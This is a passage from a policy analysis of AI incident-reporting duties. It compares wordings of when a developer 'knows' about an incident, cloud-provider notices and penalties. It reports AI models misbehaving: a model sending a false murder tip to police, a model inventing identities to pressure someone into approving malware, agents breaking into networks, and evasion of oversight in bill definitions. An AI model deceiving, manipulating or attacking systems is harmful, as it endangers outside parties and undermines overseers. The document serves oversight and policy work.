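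The ten days matter even if no report is late. A developer cannot recall stolen weights, but on day 1 it could have changed its passwords, closed the route the thief used and checked whether he had taken anything else. A prompt message from the provider would make those steps possible, but deeming the developer to have known earlier would not.

### Why providers and customers may not share

Customer confidentiality is the most obvious obstacle. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers about its new monitoring system, and many in regulated industries said only their own staff could review flagged material, which might include privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Cloud providers may object too. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* described a policy under which Anthropic kept ordinary prompts for 30 days and prompts its software flagged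 as violations for up to two years.

Privacy and communications law can also prevent sharing. The US Stored Communications Act generally prohibits companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications, unless an exception such as consent applies. It is less clear how far the Act covers prompts written for a model. Asking customers to opt in, as AWS did in June and Google still does for Fable 5, is a sensible precaution. European data-protection law also limits sharing when prompts contain personal data.

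Cloud providers and developers also compete. Google sells access to Claude and OpenAI's models alongside its own Gemini models, so a developer may hesitate to explain a weakness in its model to Google. A provider may not want to tell a developer which customers use the developer's model most, since the developer could sell to them directly. Brown (2023) notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that the cloud market may be concentrated and is already closely tied to training and running models, which suggests that developers cannot easily avoid relying on rivals.

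Under Rule 34, a developer could possess encrypted files that it cannot read. OpenAI, for example, is developing an option in which it stores customers' conversations but only the customers have the keys. A search duty that refers to "possession" should therefore cover only information that the developer can read or can get somebody else to decrypt.

Relevant records may also have been deleted. If a third party complains 45 days after an attack that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock, AWS may already have deleted the prompts, and Anthropic never had them. The customer might still have a copy. Anthropic recommends that customers on Microsoft's service keep at least 30 days of activity logs, but logs kept for only 30 days would not cover an attack 45 days earlier.

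### Notification clauses and reporting channels

A contract could require cloud providers to notify the developer within 24 hours, as suggested for evaluators, if they see signs that someone has copied the developer's weights or that the developer's model has attacked an outside system. In the weight-copying example, the developer would then know by day 1, and its report would be due by day 6.

The notice does not have to reveal anyone's conversations, since OpenAI's planned monitoring system will send only a category and a severity score. If the notice also included a reference number, the developer could ask the provider to preserve the records while the two companies worked out what they could legally share.

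Brown argues that firms that use AI systems also need a way to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them, and recommends that regulators require ways for critical information to flow through the supply chain. The EU Code already has signatories tell such firms about their reporting channels, but this does not oblige the firms to use them. Developers could require business customers to pass on a summary of any serious flag that the customer's staff had confirmed. This would work poorly for freely downloadable models, since the developer may not know who has them.

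### Separate duties on cloud providers

A law could instead require the company that runs the model to report incidents. This would fit Bedrock well, because AWS has the records and the staff to review them, while Anthropic has neither the prompts nor a right to get them. It would also avoid the need to treat AWS's knowledge as Anthropic's.

The duty to report child sexual abuse material shows that a legal obligation can justify a narrow exception to a promise not to keep data. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may store and review suspect images on Bedrock and report them to NCMEC itself. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention.

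AI incidents are harder to recognise than illegal images. A cloud provider may see a model send thousands of requests to an unfamiliar server but not know whether the customer had permission to test that server. The provider should therefore send what it knows to both the developer and the authority, but it should have to report only events that its staff have reviewed, not every automated flag.

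The AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU require each developer to report only incidents involving its own models. Google may therefore have to report an incident involving Gemini, but not one involving a Claude model that it runs for a customer.

Some related rules come closer to requiring cloud providers to tell developers when model weights are copied. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires cloud providers to send national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant security incident. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers about incidents likely to harm the service. But weights can be copied without disrupting the service, so the directive does not clearly entitle the developer to be told. Data-protection law would require a provider to notify the developer of a breach involving users' conversations, but usually not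 one involving only weights.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to report when foreign customers train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have gone to the department rather than to developers, and would have covered models being trained rather than incidents involving existing models. The proposal rested partly on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed.

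## How could the duty be worded, and what would each wording change?

A legislature could settle most of the uncertainty about what a developer knows by defining "knowing". The reporting duty could stay the same under every definition: "A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred." As in New York, the developer could not put off this deadline by deliberating. The table gives five illustrative definitions, from the narrowest to the widest, none of them quoted from a bill.

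| Wording | Model clause |
|---|---|
| Senior staff | "A developer knows a fact only when its chief executive, its head of safety or the person responsible for its incident reports is aware of it." |
| Any able employee | "A developer knows a fact when any employee able to recognise its significance is aware of it, or suspects it and deliberately avoids confirming it." |
| Detection duty | The able-employee clause, plus: "Whether or not an incident has occurred, a developer must maintain and follow reasonable procedures for detecting incidents." |
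| Reasonable search | The able-employee clause, plus: "A developer also knows any fact that a reasonable search of its records and enquiries of its staff would have revealed." |
| Outside information | The reasonable-search clause, plus: "The search includes information that the developer could reasonably obtain from firms that test, store, run or maintain its models." |

### Due dates in the hypothetical case

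In the hypothetical case, the break-in happened on day 0 and the monitor raised a flag on day 1 that nobody read. The evaluator's engineer noticed on day 3, the developer's engineer heard on day 20, and the head of safety reached a conclusion on day 34. The due dates below depend on four assumptions:

- the law covers this kind of break-in;
- what the developer's engineer heard on day 20 supports a reasonable belief, and counts even though she heard it at a wedding;
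- a reasonable search includes reading each flag within five days, so it would find the transcript by day 6;
- the developer could reasonably have arranged for the evaluator to report incidents within 24 hours, so it could have had the news by day 4.

| Wording | Deadline starts | Report due | Report due if the monitor had missed the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior staff | Day 34 at the latest | Day 37 at the latest | Day 37 at the latest |
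| Any able employee | Day 20 | Day 23 | Day 23 |
| Detection duty | Day 20 | Day 23, with a possible separate breach from day 6 | Day 23 |
| Reasonable search | Day 6 | Day 9 | Day 23 |
| Outside information | Day 4 | Day 7 | Day 7 |

Extending the search to outside firms brings the due date forward by only two days if the monitor works, but by 16 days if the monitor misses the transcript, because the developer is then unlikely to find the break-in by itself.

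The dates depend on the five-day assumption. If a reasonable developer would read its flags within two days, the report is due on day 6 under the reasonable-search wording, and the evaluator's news on day 4 comes too late to change that. If a reasonable developer could take three weeks, the engineer hears before that time is up, and the report is due on day 23. A legislature that adopts this wording should therefore set a reading time or let the regulator set one.

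A law might set five days as the standard, but developers may not meet it in practice. On 18 July 2026, a Claude model sent a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police site while performing sample tasks on random web pages, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic found out on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to *Profitable Panic*, a commentary newsletter. A false tip caught by a spam filter is hardly a critical safety incident, but the delay suggests that even a company already searching its records can take much longer than five days to notice an unfamiliar kind of event.

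An earlier due date does not guarantee an earlier report. If nobody reads the flag, the developer cannot report the break-in before day 20 under any of these wordings. The wider definitions do change the penalty. A report on day 23 is on time under the able-employee wording but 14 days late under the reasonable-search wording, so the reasonable-search wording gives the developer a reason to read its flags. The detection duty gives it a similar reason without making the report late.

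### Problems with each wording

Knowledge is easiest to prove under the senior-staff wording, but a developer then benefits from keeping bad news from the three senior staff. The law could also require employees to report suspected incidents to them within a day, which would make the developer's report in the hypothetical case due earlier, on day 24. But if the engineer tells nobody, the developer's deadline still does not start.

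Under the able-employee wording, one engineer who stays silent can make a large company miss its reporting deadline, and she may be silent because she caused the incident. An AI law could disregard what the person who caused the incident knows, as the American health-data rules do. The model clause would also let a court pool what different employees know, because it attributes facts to the developer one at a time. If a court combined the odd traffic with the stranger's complaint from day 10, the report could be due on day 13, as it might be in New York. A legislature that does not want this result should require a single employee to know all the relevant facts.

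That clause's reference to suspicion changes nothing in the hypothetical case, because nobody at the developer suspects a break-in before day 20. But if a manager had suspected one on day 5 and told staff to leave the flags alone, the report would be due on day 8.

"Reasonable procedures" is vague, so the detection duty would work best if the regulator published minimum steps and inspected developers before anything went wrong.

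Under the reasonable-search wording, a developer that finds a three-month-old incident may realise that its report is already almost three months late and be tempted to say nothing. This less obvious drawback is a serious problem for reviews like OpenAI's, which examine old records. Reducing the penalty for developers that come forward would help, but the reduction needs conditions.

Developers could object to the outside-information wording because other firms may refuse to share what they know. The words "could reasonably obtain" protect a developer that asked and was refused, or that had no good reason to ask, but they should not protect one that could easily have put a notification clause in its contracts and chose not to. The model clause also refers only to firms. Associated Press reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure someone into approving malware while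 the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The clause would not have required Anthropic to ask the institute about this, because the institute is a government body.

### California's proposals

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom announced executive order N-9-26, which asked state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that he wanted developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including break-ins like those of that summer. The order also asked how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks. The evaluators and checks could bring more incidents to light, but the reporting request is about which events count and does not address what a developer is taken to know.

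The state published its recommendations on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting among them, along with state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Neither summary mentions a new definition of "discovering" or a duty to search. The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December.

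If "discovering" still meant actual knowledge, the shorter deadline would bring the report in the hypothetical case forward from day 35 to day 22. Assuming the Medicare breach qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by 13 August, four weeks before it e-mailed the Australian government. But the change would not have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to find the breach.

The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This could help an evaluator's engineer who wants to tell Cal OES about a break-in on day 3, if the law treats her as the developer's contractor, but it would not start the developer's deadline.

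LawAI's amendments to SB 53, written in response to the executive order, would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, in order to "disincentivize willful blindness". This detection duty would go further than that, because a developer that never looks for incidents, and therefore suspects nothing, would breach it without being wilfully blind.

LawAI would keep the word "discovering", but its wider list of events would make the word easier to apply. Developers would have to report when a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously or circumvents their controls, or when someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no harm follows. An engineer can see from a transcript that a model attacked a server, and would not have to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. The developer would have much less room to argue that it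 had seen the facts but not yet discovered the incident.

In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the wider list might have mattered more than any definition of knowledge. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders found AI agents getting through the company's network. If that counted as circumventing OpenAI's controls, and the responders' knowledge counted as OpenAI's, California's present 15-day deadline would have required a report by 12 July, after the attack had begun. The 48-hour deadline proposed in November would have required it by 29 June, 12 days before the attack.

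LawAI also wants developers to report near misses, along with any other incident they consider materially relevant to national security or to the public's health or safety. It argues that such a broad category is fair because it depends on what the developer believes. But a developer can delay a report by not forming an opinion, much as it could have under the version of New York's law that Governor Hochul first agreed to.

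### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report to the US Secretary of Commerce. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9477, introduced on 25 June and referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

The bill would give a developer seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. This most naturally means that the developer must actually hold the belief, and that the belief must be reasonable. New York's trigger is stricter on developers because it requires only facts that would support such a belief. Under the bill, a developer could argue that the seven days had not begun if an engineer had read a damning transcript but managers had not decided what it showed. The bill does not specify whose belief counts, and it does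 not require developers to look for incidents.

It would cover far more events than the state laws do, including attempts to evade oversight or obtain unauthorised access to systems. It would also cover near misses in which luck or a third party, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. It would exclude behaviour that a test was designed to elicit, but only if the model is not in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would act if it were. Each report would have to give the date, or approximate period, when the developer discovered the information. This is useful because it commits the developer early to a date that investigators can later compare with its records.

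Another federal proposal gives outsiders a larger role. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft that would require large developers to report critical safety incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. If a licensed outside verifier discovered a potential hazard, the developer would have to report it or face a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This provision covers information from one kind of outsider. A deadline that ran from the verifier's discovery would attribute the verifier's knowledge to the developer, while one that ran from when the verifier told the developer would depend on the developer's actual knowledge.

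Obernolte introduced a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in July. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws and create a confidential channel for developers and the public to report incidents. It criticises the bill for omitting the draft's whistleblower protections. Without them, an employee who reported what she knew through the channel might lose her job.

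California could accept a federal standard even if Congress did not override its law. SB 53, as reprinted by Counsel Stack, lets Cal OES designate a federal law whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. If California adopted a reasonable-search standard, a federal law based on actual knowledge might no longer qualify, even with a shorter deadline.

### What developers have asked for

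Developers' public requests have mostly concerned who should make the rules. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that in 2025 OpenAI opposed SB 53 and argued for a national policy. Anthropic also preferred federal rules, but said AI would advance before Washington agreed on them. By September 2026, OpenAI was calling for mandatory national regulation. LawAI reports that OpenAI has also called for common global standards for incident reporting and published a framework for sharing information voluntarily. As reported, none of these requests specifies what a developer should be taken to know.

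Common standards would probably have to specify when the reporting period starts. If one country counted from when an engineer became aware of a break-in and another from when a search should have found it, reports of the same break-in would be due on different days, even if both countries allowed 72 hours.

The table shows how the main proposals would apply to the hypothetical case, assuming that the engineer's knowledge on day 20 counts as the developer's and that she believes what she has heard.

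| Rule | Does it change what counts as knowledge? | Does it widen the list of events? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | — | — | Day 35, if the break-in qualifies at all |
| November recommendations, as summarised | No change mentioned | Yes | Day 22 |
| LawAI's amendments | No, but they add a detection duty | Yes | Day 35 |
| Moran's bill | Yes: "knows, or reasonably believes" | Yes | Day 27 |

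### An early notice, then a full report

Moran's bill would require an initial report within the seven days, or sooner if the Secretary of Commerce so decides, followed by supplements as the developer learns more. The EU Code already works similarly. A law could go further by starting the first deadline when an employee reasonably suspects an incident. The developer would send a short notice within 72 hours, followed by a full report within, say, 30 days. It would then no longer gain time by arguing that it had only suspected the break-in.

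The state could receive many false alarms and some wrong explanations. In July, for example, Anthropic explained its models' break-ins with more confidence than its evidence supported. The notice should therefore contain only the model, the time and the observed events, leaving causes for the full report. The law should also require the notice only after a person has looked at the transcript. In the earlier example of ten million transcripts, a monitor and a second screen left 216 for people to read. If reviewers could dismiss all but 30, the developer would send 30 notices, about 16 of them for real events. That seems manageable for a state office with a few technical staff, and the developer could withdraw a mistaken notice with a one-sentence message.

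### Signed statements that a search was made

A law could also require a named officer to sign a statement every three months describing the developer's search, including any records it left out and any serious flags nobody had read. The statement could conveniently go in the quarterly risk reports that LawAI has proposed. The developer would have to make it even if the search found nothing, so the duty would not depend on an incident coming to light.

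Suppose the quarter in the hypothetical case ends on day 15. The officer would have to ask whether any serious flags were still unread, and would learn that the one from day 1 was. To make an honest statement, the officer would then have to disclose the backlog or get someone to clear it.

Such statements can easily become a formality. An officer who does not understand the monitoring system may sign whatever the staff prepare, and the company's lawyers will probably make the text as bland as they can. The law could make this harder by requiring numbers, such as how many flags were over five days old and how many planted incidents the monitor had caught. A regulator can check these against the developer's records. The officer should certify only that the search took place. A careful officer could never be sure that no incident occurred, and might refuse to sign a statement saying so.

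### Protection for developers that report promptly

LawAI suggests that the EU could create a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation, which protects people from sanctions when they report incidents. A milder option would be for the AI Office to announce that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith and focus on monitoring them instead of fining them. Under the EU Code, reporting an incident already does not count as admitting wrongdoing.

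Moran's bill gives developers much stronger protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or prosecution, and no federal, state or local government could use its contents to regulate the developer or take enforcement action. There are exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for responding to a danger. The developer would still be liable for the incident if someone proved the case with information obtained independently of the report.

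Victims could lose out under this arrangement because they might have no evidence besides the developer's report. The Australian government, for example, did not notice the Medicare breach until OpenAI told it. Developers do have reason to fear their own reports, since California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its AI agents' attacks in the week of the November recommendations. But a narrower protection could still encourage reporting. A law could reduce the penalty for a late report while leaving victims free to sue and regulators free to act on what they learn.

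That reduction should apply only if the developer had followed reasonable detection procedures, or should leave some penalty in place if it had not. Suppose the law used the reasonable-search wording but forgave every late report made within 72 hours of someone at the developer actually finding out. A report on day 23 in the hypothetical case would then go unpunished, as it would under the able-employee wording, and the developer would have no more reason to read its flags.

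### Penalties that depend on fault

A sensible scale would set no penalty for a developer that searched properly and missed an incident, some penalty for a careless search, a larger one for deliberately not looking, and the largest for concealing a known incident. Moran's bill leaves the amount, up to $2 million, to the Secretary of Commerce, who would weigh culpability and good faith.

The bill also treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. Daily penalties make sense for concealment, since a developer that is hiding an incident can report it at any time. Combined with a reasonable-search standard, however, they could also punish carelessness very heavily. A report due on day 9 and filed on day 23 could cost up to $28 million, and one filed 90 days late could cost $180 million. A developer that discovered an incident that old might decide that staying silent was worth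 the risk. Daily penalties should therefore begin only once somebody at the developer actually knows about the incident.

Developers will claim that their failures were honest, and a regulator can rarely prove what someone was thinking. The law could therefore treat a missed incident as careless unless the developer can produce a record of a reasonable search. The developer is in the best position to keep that record, and one that searched properly should have little trouble producing it. Concealment will still be difficult to prove, but dated notices from evaluators and the developer's own access logs would help.

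### Lighter duties for smaller developers

California already distinguishes between developers by size. Every frontier developer must report incidents (Mayer Brown, 2025), but only large developers need a framework for identifying incidents. During the bill's passage, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

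A model's ability to break into a server does not depend on its developer's revenue. A company with 50 employees and one very capable model could cause the same incident as OpenAI, and would probably have fewer people watching. This is a strong argument against exempting small developers from reporting, but a weaker one against requiring a simpler search from them.

Much of the cost of a search depends on the number of transcripts. At the illustrative prices used earlier, AI review of 100,000 transcripts a month would cost $1,000. If the monitor flagged 100 of them, checking the flags at five minutes each would take a little over eight hours and cost about $830. Building and testing a monitor costs more per transcript when there are few, so a regulator could let small developers use a shared or purchased monitor and sign a search statement once a year instead of every quarter. It should still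 expect them to read severe alerts as quickly as other developers do, because the people whose systems a model enters need the warning just as soon.
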